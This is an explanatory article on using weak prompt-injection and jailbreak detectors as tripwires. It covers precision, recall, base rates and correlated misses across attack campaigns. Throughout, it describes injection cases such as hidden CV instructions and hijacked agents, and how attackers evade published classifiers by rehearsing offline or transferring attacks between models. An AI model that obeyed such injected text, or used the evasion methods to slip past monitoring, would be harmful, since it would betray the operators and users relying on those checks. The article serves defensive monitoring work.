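# Low-recall detectors as tripwires for AI misuse and attacks

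## Attacks on AI systems, and how detectors are scored

A low-recall detector is a rule, classifier or model that flags some attacks on an AI system but misses most of them. Many filters around products built on large language models, such as chatbots and AI agents, fit this description. Used as a barrier, which blocks whatever it flags, such a detector prevents few attacks. It may still work as a tripwire, because its alarms can reveal that attacks are happening whether or not it stops them. How much an operator can learn from the alarms depends on what the detector counts as an attack and how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

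### Misuse, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The simplest case is open misuse. A user asks a model for something the operator forbids, such as a hundred fake reviews of a restaurant, and doesn't try to disguise the request.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or told it not to do. For example, if a school instructs its AI maths tutor never to give final answers, a pupil who talks the tutor into giving one has jailbroken it.

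Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a harmless example of someone telling a translation app to ignore its directions and print a joke instead of a translation. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the attacker needs no access to the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

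Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text as a single stream. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by passing commands and data separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. They only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Detection is one of several partial remedies.

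Writers define these terms differently, which affects any count of attacks. For OpenAI, a prompt injection comes from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, so the translation joke would not qualify. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attack". The software developer Simon Willison had objected that an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* wrongly filed jailbreaks under prompt injection. The two categories do overlap, since a user can type an injection meant to jailbreak the model.

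Public incident counts do not show how common these attacks are. The security non-profit OWASP ranks the main risks to applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) says its latest list is based on thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but a ranking by raw incidents would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if most of them went unnoticed.

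### What detectors look at

The crudest detector is a phrase list, which raises an alarm whenever text matches one of its keywords or patterns. It needs few resources, and anyone can see why it raised an alarm. David C warns against using one to block attacks, because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

A more careful version gives each pattern a weight. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built a scorer that adds points for signs such as attempts to replace earlier instructions or imitate the system's own messages. It raises a separate flag, which they call a tripwire alert, when strong signs occur together or the total is very high. The scorer also records which rules fired, so a person reviewing the alarm can check the reasons for it.

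Small trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both far smaller than a chatbot. Meta trained them on a large collection of known attacks mixed with ordinary text. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's model card for the pair, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it is harmful or likely to work. An alarm therefore indicates an attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The definition doesn't cover open misuse, such as generating fake reviews. Meta recommends using the classifiers for monitoring as well as blocking, to find patterns of misuse and the people responsible.

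The security company Protect AI offers a comparable classifier with a narrower scope. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the classifier covers only injections in English and does not detect jailbreaks. An operator who ran both products on the same traffic would get different counts, partly because the products' definitions differ.

A language model can also serve as a judge of prompts or replies. Llama Guard, a well-known example, is a separate model that classifies a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Its training covers a general list of safety categories, with no special focus on injection.

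All of these detectors examine text, whereas rules on behaviour examine what the system does. Such rules matter most for agents, which can call tools to search a database or send an email, for example. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of one, though they may also be a sign of an ordinary bug. OpenAI's Safe Url check monitors information leaving an agent rather than the wording of the prompt that led to it.

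### Scoring a detector

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a month and 1,000 of them are attacks. Its detector flags 20% of the attacks and 0.01% of the harmless requests. Every request falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is an attack and whether the detector flags it.

| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | about 100 | about 300 |
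| Not flagged | 800 | about 998,900 | about 999,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all items that are attacks, here 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, about 100 out of 999,000. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, 200 out of about 300, or 67%.

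The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. In this example, only one harmless request in 10,000 sets off the detector, yet a third of its alarms are false because harmless requests outnumber attacks by 999 to one.

Measuring recall requires knowing which items are attacks, so published figures come from labeled test sets, and they vary widely from test to test. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran several detectors on 3,918 prompts, of which 2,070 were injections. They then ran the same detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for example because they discuss computer security. The table compares their results with the developers' own.

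| Detector | Recall in the developer's own test | Recall in Shire and Kim's test | Share of attack-like harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | none | 3.5% | 23% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 97.5% | 37% | 15% |
| Protect AI | 99.7% | 86% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | none | 42% | 18% |

The gap for Prompt Guard 2 has more than one cause. Meta tested it on jailbreaks, at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, while Shire and Kim tested it on injections at its default setting. Llama Guard's 42% comes from a small model with general training, so it is a poor guide to what a larger judge with suitable instructions could do. The last column is a stress test, so it does not estimate how often these detectors would misfire on ordinary traffic, where few prompts resemble the ones tested.

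The phrase list is the closest of the four to the detector in the worked example, though its recall is even lower. It caught about 72 of 2,070 attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, which gives it a precision of 100%. But the test contained only 1,848 harmless prompts. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.16%, sixteen times the rate in the example, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

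Precision on a test is an even worse guide to live performance than recall is. Protect AI reports a precision of 91.6% on 20,000 prompts that its classifier was not trained on. The recall and accuracy on the same model card imply that about half of those prompts were attacks and that the classifier flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. If its error rates stayed the same but attacks were as rare as in the worked example, about 1% of its alarms would be real.

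### Moving the threshold

Most trained classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives sample scores of 0.001 for a greeting and 1.000 for a blunt instruction to ignore everything said before. Any sensible threshold separates those two, but other attacks and harmless texts have overlapping scores. Lowering the threshold catches more of the attacks but also flags more of the harmless texts.

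When Shire and Kim lowered the threshold on Protect AI's classifier from 0.5 to 0.002, its recall rose from 86% to 91%, but the share of harmless prompts resembling attacks that it flagged also rose, from 22% to 32%.

Akinrele and Gowda fixed the false positive rate and measured recall. They trained a classifier from the DeBERTa family, which Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's model also belong to, and tested it on 384 harmful and 384 harmless prompts from sources it had not seen in training. It caught 34% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, 52% at 5%, and 59% at 10%. If those rates held for the service with a million requests, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% would catch about 250 more attacks and add about 90,000 false alarms.

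An operator who wants a barrier may have to accept such a trade-off or let most attacks through. An operator who wants a tripwire can instead raise the threshold until false alarms are few enough for someone to read every alarm. The false positive rate of 0.01% in the worked example reflects that choice. A test with 384 harmless prompts can't measure a rate that low, since a single false alarm already amounts to 0.26%. Measuring it takes at least tens of thousands of harmless items, preferably from the service's own traffic.

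Recall at a strict threshold also depends on the test set. Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard, a toolkit whose injection scanner runs Protect AI's classifier, on a set that included both attacks and harmless prompts that imitate their wording. With the false positive rate held at 1%, it caught none of the attacks. On a larger and more conventional set of injections, the same scanner had the highest recall of the detectors they compared at that false positive rate. A figure such as "20% recall" therefore describes performance on a particular mix of attacks and a particular kind of harmless traffic, at one threshold.

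### Attempts, campaigns and actors

The 1,000 attacks in the worked example are attempts, meaning single attacking inputs or actions. A campaign is a series of attempts by one actor, who may be a person or a group, towards one aim. The 200 true alarms might come from 200 strangers who each tried something once, or from a single campaign by one person who spent an afternoon trying variations. A detector with 20% recall on attempts may have much higher recall on campaigns, because it has many chances to catch each one.

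A detector may score items smaller than a single attempt. Prompt Guard 2 takes at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan each one, so one long web page can set off several alarms. Anyone comparing two counts needs to know whether each is of segments, pages, requests or accounts.

The operator of the service never sees the four-cell table. The logs show about 300 flagged requests and 999,700 others, but not which are attacks. The same 300 alarms could come from a service that nobody is attacking, if the detector's false positive rate were 0.03% instead of 0.01%. They could also come from a service under 10,000 attacks, if the detector caught only 2% of them. The operator therefore can't work out the number of attacks from the number of alarms alone.

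## Why a detector can fail to stop attacks and still reveal them

It is easier to find out that attacks are happening than to count them. An attacker who keeps trying gives even a weak detector many chances to raise an alarm. Repeated attempts also defeat a detector meant to block attacks, because each one is another chance for an attack to get through.

### One miss and one hit

Network security specialists argued about this asymmetry long before language models were widely used. Their "defender's dilemma" was that a defender has to protect every machine on a company's network, because an intruder needs only one weak machine to get in. Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, replied that intruders have a dilemma too, because they leave many traces and the defender needs to notice only one to start an investigation. The further an intrusion spreads, the more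 likely someone is to notice it. Bejtlich offered the argument to people who have to justify monitoring a network when they can't prevent intrusions.

Applied to attacks on an AI system, the argument has four premises:

1. The attacker makes many attempts.
2. A barrier fails if a single attempt gets past it.
3. A tripwire works if the detector flags a single attempt and somebody recognises the alarm as real.
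4. The attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of setting off the detector, whatever happened to the others.

If a detector with recall r is used as a filter, it blocks all n attempts with probability rⁿ, so at least one gets past it with probability 1 − rⁿ. The same detector flags at least one attempt with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, a filter that blocks 95% of them has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of letting at least one through. A detector with 5% recall has the same 99.4% chance of flagging at least one, because it misses 95% of attempts.

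In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison says he distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He is judging these products as barriers. A much weaker detector can still work as a tripwire, since it only has to catch one of many attempts. By the tripwire formula, a detector with 20% recall, as in the earlier example, has a 95% chance of raising an alarm within 14 attempts. The phrase list that caught 3.5% of injections in Shire and Kim's test would need 85 attempts to reach the same chance.

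Some attackers make hundreds of attempts. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. That is nearly 600 attempts per person, or about 45 per person for each model. But contestants want to win, whereas someone who pastes a jailbreak into a chatbot out of curiosity may give up after two or three tries.

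An injection that gets past a filter can still fail, because the model may ignore it. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports about one policy violation for every 25 chats in Gray Swan's public contests. Suppose attackers do slightly better, and one in 20 unblocked attempts works. Against a filter that blocks 95% of attempts, an attacker has a 22% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and needs about 1,000 attempts to raise that chance to 92%. Such a filter is useful against attackers who give up early.

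A tripwire is also less likely to catch attackers who stop once they succeed. Suppose a detector with 5% recall records the attempts it flags but doesn't block them, and one attempt in twenty works. The detector raises its first alarm before the first success, or on the same attempt, in only 51% of campaigns. In the rest, the attacker succeeds unnoticed, and if they stop there, the detector never raises an alarm. The 99.4% figure applies to attackers who make all 100 attempts, either because the system resists them or because they want to succeed more than once.

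In one experiment, a detector failed to stop an automated attacker on most tasks but would have revealed it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put the detector in front of a browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The detector checked every page and replaced any page it flagged with a notice. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and revised its prompt injection after each failure. Its first attempt was always an existing injection from the researchers' benchmark, most of which came from live websites. The detector blocked 94.5% of those first attempts, but by the 64th the attacker had succeeded on 84% of the tasks, compared with 94% without the detector.

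Those figures imply that on at least 78% of the tasks, the detector flagged the first attempt and the attacker eventually succeeded. An operator reading the alarms would have known about nearly all of these campaigns from the start. However, the set-up favoured the tripwire. A careful attacker would not open with a known injection, and this detector's recall on known injections is far higher than that of the tripwires discussed so far. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, so on a service where attacks are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

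Whether a detection stops an attack depends on what the system does next. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence for agents that use this protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The defence can allow a request, refer it to a person or deny it. They ran it on 5,000 test records, about 70% of them attacks. In its simpler configuration, it referred or denied 94.8% of the attacks but denied only 0.8%. Its recall is high if referrals count as detections, but in practice it works almost purely as an alarm. It also referred 10.2% of the harmless records to a person and denied another 1.5%. At that referral rate, the service with a million requests a month would send its reviewers about 102,000 harmless ones.

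Language models can follow injections that they flag when asked to look for them. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to look for injections in web pages and, in a separate test, to carry out users' tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page in the detection test.

### Misses that go together

The weakest of the four premises is that the detector catches or misses each attempt independently. The attempts in a campaign come from one person or group with one aim, and often share a style, so a detector that misses one attempt is more likely to miss the next.

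Suppose that 90% of campaigns use a style of attack that the detector never flags, while 10% use a style that it flags half the time. If all campaigns are equally long, average recall is still 5% (0.1 × 0.5). In a campaign of 100 attempts, the detector is almost certain to flag at least one if the attacker uses the detectable style. Only about 10% of campaigns therefore raise an alarm, compared with 99.4% if every attempt had an independent 5% chance of being flagged.

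| Attempts per campaign | Share raising an alarm if recall is 5% for every campaign | Share if recall is 50% for a tenth of campaigns and zero for the rest | Share if recall is 50% for a tenth and 1% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | over 99.9% |

The share of campaigns that raise an alarm is the average of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ across campaigns, where r is the detector's recall on a campaign and n is the number of attempts in it. As r increases, this curve rises steeply and then flattens, so extra recall on campaigns that the detector would catch anyway can't make up for recall near zero on others. For a given average recall, variation in recall between campaigns therefore lowers the share that raise an alarm, as long as they involve more than one attempt. In long campaigns, whether recall on the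 common style is zero or 1% matters more than the average recall.

Correlated misses matter less if the operator only wants to know whether anyone is attacking the service. If each campaign has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, and campaigns are independent, then 44 campaigns give a 99% chance of at least one alarm. The operator learns that attacks are happening but misses most of the campaigns.

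Correlation also helps barriers stop more campaigns. A filter that blocks 95% of attempts might block every attempt in 95% of campaigns and none in the others, so only 5% of campaigns would get past it. Assuming independence therefore underestimates barriers and overestimates tripwires. In practice, though, an attacker whose attempts keep failing can change style, and the barrier then has to block the new style too.

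Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a test set that happened to contain 1,120 groups of identical texts, and their stand-alone rule engine reached the same decision on every text within a group. Resending the same text to a detector of this kind therefore doesn't increase the chance of detection, and the n in the formula should count only attempts that differ. A language model used as a judge is a partial exception. The one that reviews uncertain cases in another configuration of their defence gave differing verdicts in 23 of 360 groups of identical texts.

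A detector is more likely to catch an attack if it sees several versions of it, but the gain is smaller than it would be if its misses were independent. Chen and colleagues showed detectors each page in three text formats, all containing the complete injection. GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, caught 74% of the attacks in its best format and 88% in at least one of the three. With independent misses, it would have caught about 97% in at least one.

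Models' own resistance to injection follows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for this older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The large gap at 100 attempts is presumably because some attacks had almost no chance of working however often the attacker tried.

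### Recall by attack type and setting

Whether misses are correlated in this way depends partly on how evenly a detector performs across kinds of attack. A phrase list is likely to perform very unevenly, because it can repeatedly flag an attacker who uses stock wording but may never flag one who avoids it. This is why David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, warns against using one as a barrier. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

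Tests of other pattern-based detectors support his warning. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) compares results from three academic benchmarks and reports average recall of about 99% on attempts to extract private data and 92% on explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. On subtler indirect injections, recall averaged only 37% and ranged from 12% to 75%. Attacks that steal data or openly override instructions tend to contain distinctive text, such as a web address or a stock phrase, which patterns match easily.

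Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a similar spread for their stand-alone rule engine of 93 patterns. It caught 92% of attempts to extract data but only 53% of the records labelled "semantic attack", a category with no definition in the test set. Adding more detection layers and using a different set of rules raised recall on that category to 93% and narrowed the gap between categories, but also produced the many false alarms mentioned above.

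A trained classifier can perform even more evenly across kinds of attack. Shire and Kim tested two classifiers on six kinds of injection, 1,097 prompts in all, and both caught at least 95% of every kind. One, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for the task with extra training on labelled examples, flagged 1.3% of harmless prompts. This is evidence that detectors don't always have large blind spots. But a detector usually does well on the kinds of attack its training covered, and this test didn't measure how either classifier would do on a style that nobody had collected.

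| Detector | Kind of attack it caught most often | Kind it caught least often |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based detection (*Beyond Pattern Matching*) | Data extraction, about 99% | Subtle indirect injection, about 37% |
| Rule engine (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş) | Data extraction, 92% | "Semantic attack", 53% |
| Layered defence (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş) | Prompt injection, 98% | "Semantic attack", 93% |
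| Fine-tuned DeBERTa (Shire and Kim) | Role play, 100% | Direct override, 96% |

The table leaves out one category for which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had only a single record.

Recall also depends on the text around an attack. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared 2,493 pairs of texts, each pair presenting the same attack alone and inside a standard frame that imitated an agent's exchange with its tools. The rule engine flagged 43% of the attacks alone and 68% in the frame, though some of that gain came from suspicious phrases in the frames themselves. The layered defence also wrongly flagged 21% of harmless texts when they stood alone, but only 3% of the same texts in a neutral frame.

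The format of a web page can have a comparable effect. When models in Chen and colleagues' tests read the page as Markdown, a simplified text format, recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three kinds of attack but by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. An operator who changes how an agent reads pages may therefore change both the number of alarms and the mix of attacks that trigger them.

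Differences between test sets are larger. Protect AI's classifier caught 86% of the injections in Shire and Kim's test. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it caught 8% of indirect injections and none of the openly harmful requests, which are outside its stated scope. An operator who relied on this classifier to reveal open misuse would probably see no alarms, however long the campaign.

The same study used a Llama model as a judge and tried four versions of its instructions. Across the versions, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. Another classifier, from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. It would make a worse tripwire than many detectors with far lower recall, because an alert would be almost no evidence of an attack.

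These benchmarks all measure recall on separate prompts, but the tripwire argument depends most on recall over whole campaigns. A recall of 8% could mean that every attacker faces an 8% chance of an alarm on each attempt, in which case a campaign of 100 attempts would almost certainly raise one. It could also mean that 8% of attackers use a style the detector always flags and the rest use styles it never flags, in which case 92% of campaigns would raise no alarm. Most detectors probably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where would require records of what real attackers tried, in order.

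### Rehearsed attacks and one-shot attacks

A tripwire catches fewer attackers if they can test their attacks against the detector first. Meta and Protect AI publish their classifiers, so anyone can run a copy in private and then send the service mostly attempts that the detector misses. In the earlier example, if half of the attackers with a detectable style did this successfully, the share of campaigns raising an alarm would fall from 10% to 5%.

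Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defence can beat published detectors most of the time. They concede that detectors are easy to deploy and still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This matters more for a tripwire than for a barrier, because catching people who attack without first studying the defence can reveal that a service has become a target, even if they are less skilled than the attackers who escape detection.

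Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need by developing an attack on another model first. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over from one model to another, so an attack developed this way may have a good chance of working. An attack that works half the time takes two attempts on average to succeed, and a detector with 5% recall has just under a 10% chance of flagging at least one of two attempts.

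If an attacker makes only one attempt, the chance of an alarm is just the detector's recall on that kind of attack. A detector with 5% recall has a one-in-twenty chance of flagging a user who asks a chatbot once for a batch of fake reviews.

Many agents may read the same injection on a web page, but the extra readings add no information if every agent runs the same fixed detector on the same text in the same format. Extra readings help when something about them differs. For example, GPT-OSS caught more of the attacks after reading them in three formats.

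*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a second post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, concedes that intruders are harder to detect when they stay briefly and take little data, but adds that both conditions are good for the defender. This is less reassuring when an AI agent has access to email, since a single message can give away a password or a confidential file.

### Watching for failed attempts

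In his guidance, David C also argues for monitoring that does not depend on recognising an attack's wording. He describes language models as "inherently confusable", meaning that an attacker may always find a way to get one to misuse its privileges. He therefore advises developers to limit what the model can do. For instance, it shouldn't have access to privileged tools while it processes emails from strangers. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

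Monitoring is meant to detect what these limits do not prevent. Developers should work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want from it, and what normal use looks like. They should then log enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include all of the model's inputs and outputs, its tool use, and its API calls (requests to other software). They can show the failed calls that an attacker causes while refining an attack.

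Honing an attack produces the repeated attempts that the formula counts, and the failed calls provide a signal that doesn't depend on the attacker's phrasing. Text detectors often share blind spots, so adding a second one may reveal few extra campaigns. A rule based on failed calls may miss different campaigns than the text detectors do. Suppose honing an attack sets off such a rule on only 2% of attempts, whatever the style. The rule would raise an alarm in 87% of 100-attempt campaigns, including those that a text detector never flags. Ordinary bugs also cause failed calls, so the operator would still have to distinguish them from attacks.

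David C bases the argument on how attackers are likely to behave and gives no figures on how often failed calls have exposed an attacker. The argument is strongest when attackers can't rehearse elsewhere, for example because an agent uses a company's private tools. Attackers may also have to experiment on the real target because success rates can differ widely between settings. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

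An attacker targeting a widely available assistant can refine the attack using their own account. The failed calls then appear in the logs of the company that runs the assistant, while the eventual victim may see only the finished attack.

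## What an alarm shows and what silence shows

An alarm is evidence of an attack and silence is evidence against one, but the two can differ enormously in strength. A tripwire that misses most attacks can still raise alarms worth acting on, as long as it rarely flags harmless items. If it flags them often, false alarms will greatly outnumber real ones.

### Two likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the odds that a given request is an attack are 1 to 9,999. A piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears with attacks divided by how often it appears with harmless requests. A detector has two such ratios:

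- For an alarm: recall / false positive rate
- For silence: (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

The table applies them to a detector with 20% recall on a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack.

| | False positive rate 0.01% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm multiplies the odds by | 2,000 | 20 |
| Chance of an attack after an alarm | 17% | 0.2% |
| Silence multiplies the odds by | 0.80 | 0.81 |
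| Chance of an attack after silence | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 12,400 |

At the lower false positive rate, about one alarm in six is real. At a rate of 1%, where Meta measured the recall of Prompt Guard 2, there are 500 false alarms for every real one. In both cases, silence lowers the odds of an attack by only about a fifth.

Halving recall weakens an alarm as evidence exactly as much as doubling the false positive rate does. The false positive rate matters more in practice because it can vary much more. A detector with 20% recall can improve its recall at most fivefold, which would raise the chance of an attack after an alarm from 17% to 50%. Its false positive rate could easily be 100 times higher or lower. If an operator tightens the threshold until recall halves and false alarms fall tenfold, each alarm becomes five times as strong as evidence.

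### The base-rate problem

Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every one of those records would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, cutting its recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%.

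He also considered how false alarms affect the people who read them. He knew of no experiments with security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. They may then ignore every alarm, even if there are few enough to investigate. By that standard, a precision of 17% is poor. It may still be workable on a service with a million requests a month, where staff would have about four alarms a day to read.

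In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even rule-based detectors could reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions. He urged designers to leave out any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity. That advice is easier to follow for a tripwire, because its designer can give up recall to reduce false alarms.

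The same problem affects detectors for language models. Shire and Kim calculated how precision would change as injections became rarer, using the two classifiers that caught at least 95% of every kind of injection in their test. With nine harmless prompts for each injection, 89.3% of the DeBERTa model's alarms would be real. With 999 harmless prompts for each injection, only 7.0% would be. Precision for the other classifier, the smaller DistilBERT, would fall from 81.3% to 3.8%. An alarm from the DeBERTa model multiplies the odds that a prompt is an injection by about 75 at every base rate, but those odds start much lower when injections are rare.

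Leong (2026) studied a much weaker signal in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets malicious text into the notes that an AI agent keeps between sessions, and the agent later acts on it. Leong's rule flags an agent when it looks something up in its memory and then sends a message. Many of these attacks require that sequence, but an agent also follows it when it looks up a colleague's address before emailing them. In tests with 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of the rule's alarms would be real. Leong concludes that the sequence is a precondition of the attack but doesn't prove malice.

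The table compares these detectors with the worked example. The memory rule's figures are based on an assumed recall of 98%, which is consistent with Leong's 3.85%. The last column extends all the calculations to rarer attacks.

| Detector | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Precision if 1 item in 10 is an attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recall, 0.01% false positive rate | 2,000 | 99.6% | 95% | 67% | 17% |
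| 20% recall, 1% false positive rate | 20 | 69% | 17% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| DeBERTa (Shire and Kim) | 75 | 89% | 43% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| DistilBERT (Shire and Kim) | 39 | 81% | 28% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Memory rule, lowest false positive rate (Leong) | 4 | 31% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Memory rule, highest false positive rate (Leong) | 1.7 | 16% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

When one item in 1,000 is an attack, the detector in the top row has nearly ten times the precision of the DeBERTa model, even though it misses four attacks in five and the DeBERTa model misses hardly any. The top-row detector's false positive rate is an assumption, however.

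That rate can change even if the detector doesn't. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends and send suspicious sessions to an analyst. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds that a session was hijacked by between 2 and 6.5 (its likelihood ratio). A company's alarms could become less informative when it starts serving security researchers, whose harmless sessions can resemble attacks.

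Published tests can easily hide this problem. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items. None varied that share. The same problem affects scans of the web for injected text, since harmless pages vastly outnumber pages with injections.

### An item, an actor or the whole service

An alarm might support the claim that the flagged item is an attack, that the actor behind it is hostile, or that someone is attacking the service. Each claim needs different evidence.

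The natural next step for a single flagged item is a closer look. Akinrele and Gowda cite research on classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or to a person. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the real attacks they see and 1% of the false alarms. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 90, so it raises the chance that a flagged item is an attack from 17% to 95%. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, a confirmation raises the chance from 0.2% to only 15%. The detector and reviewer together catch 18% of attacks, only slightly fewer than the 20% the detector catches alone.

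This only works if the reviewer's 1% error rate holds for items the detector has already flagged. The harmless items among these are the ones that look most like attacks, so a reviewer who rarely errs on ordinary traffic may do much worse on them. A second check can also look for a feature that harmless items share. Leong's check for agent emails to unfamiliar kinds of recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders. Combining it with the memory rule still flagged 45%. An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the memory rule as a first filter before such a check, but Leong withdrew the recommendation.

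To judge an actor, an operator has to consider everything the account has sent. If a detector falsely flags 0.01% of harmless requests, a company that sends 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so a single alarm is weak evidence against a heavy user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly points out that hackers are so rare among users that someone who sets off one alarm may still be unlikely to be a hacker. Because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, the paper analyses "waiting-time" policies for responding to them.

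An operator can simply wait for a second alarm from the same account before acting. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile, each account sends ten requests, and every request from a hostile account is an attack. With 20% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, an account with at least one alarm has an 8% chance of being hostile. With at least two alarms, the chance is over 99%, because only about one harmless account in two million sets off two. But waiting for the second alarm reduces the share of hostile accounts caught from 89% to 62%.

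However, that calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across accounts. Suppose instead that they all come from one in every 1,000 harmless users, whose work sets off the detector on a tenth of their requests. The overall false positive rate is still 0.01%, but an account with at least two alarms now has only a 19% chance of being hostile. Repeated alarms on one account may then mean only that the detector keeps misclassifying a harmless user's requests.

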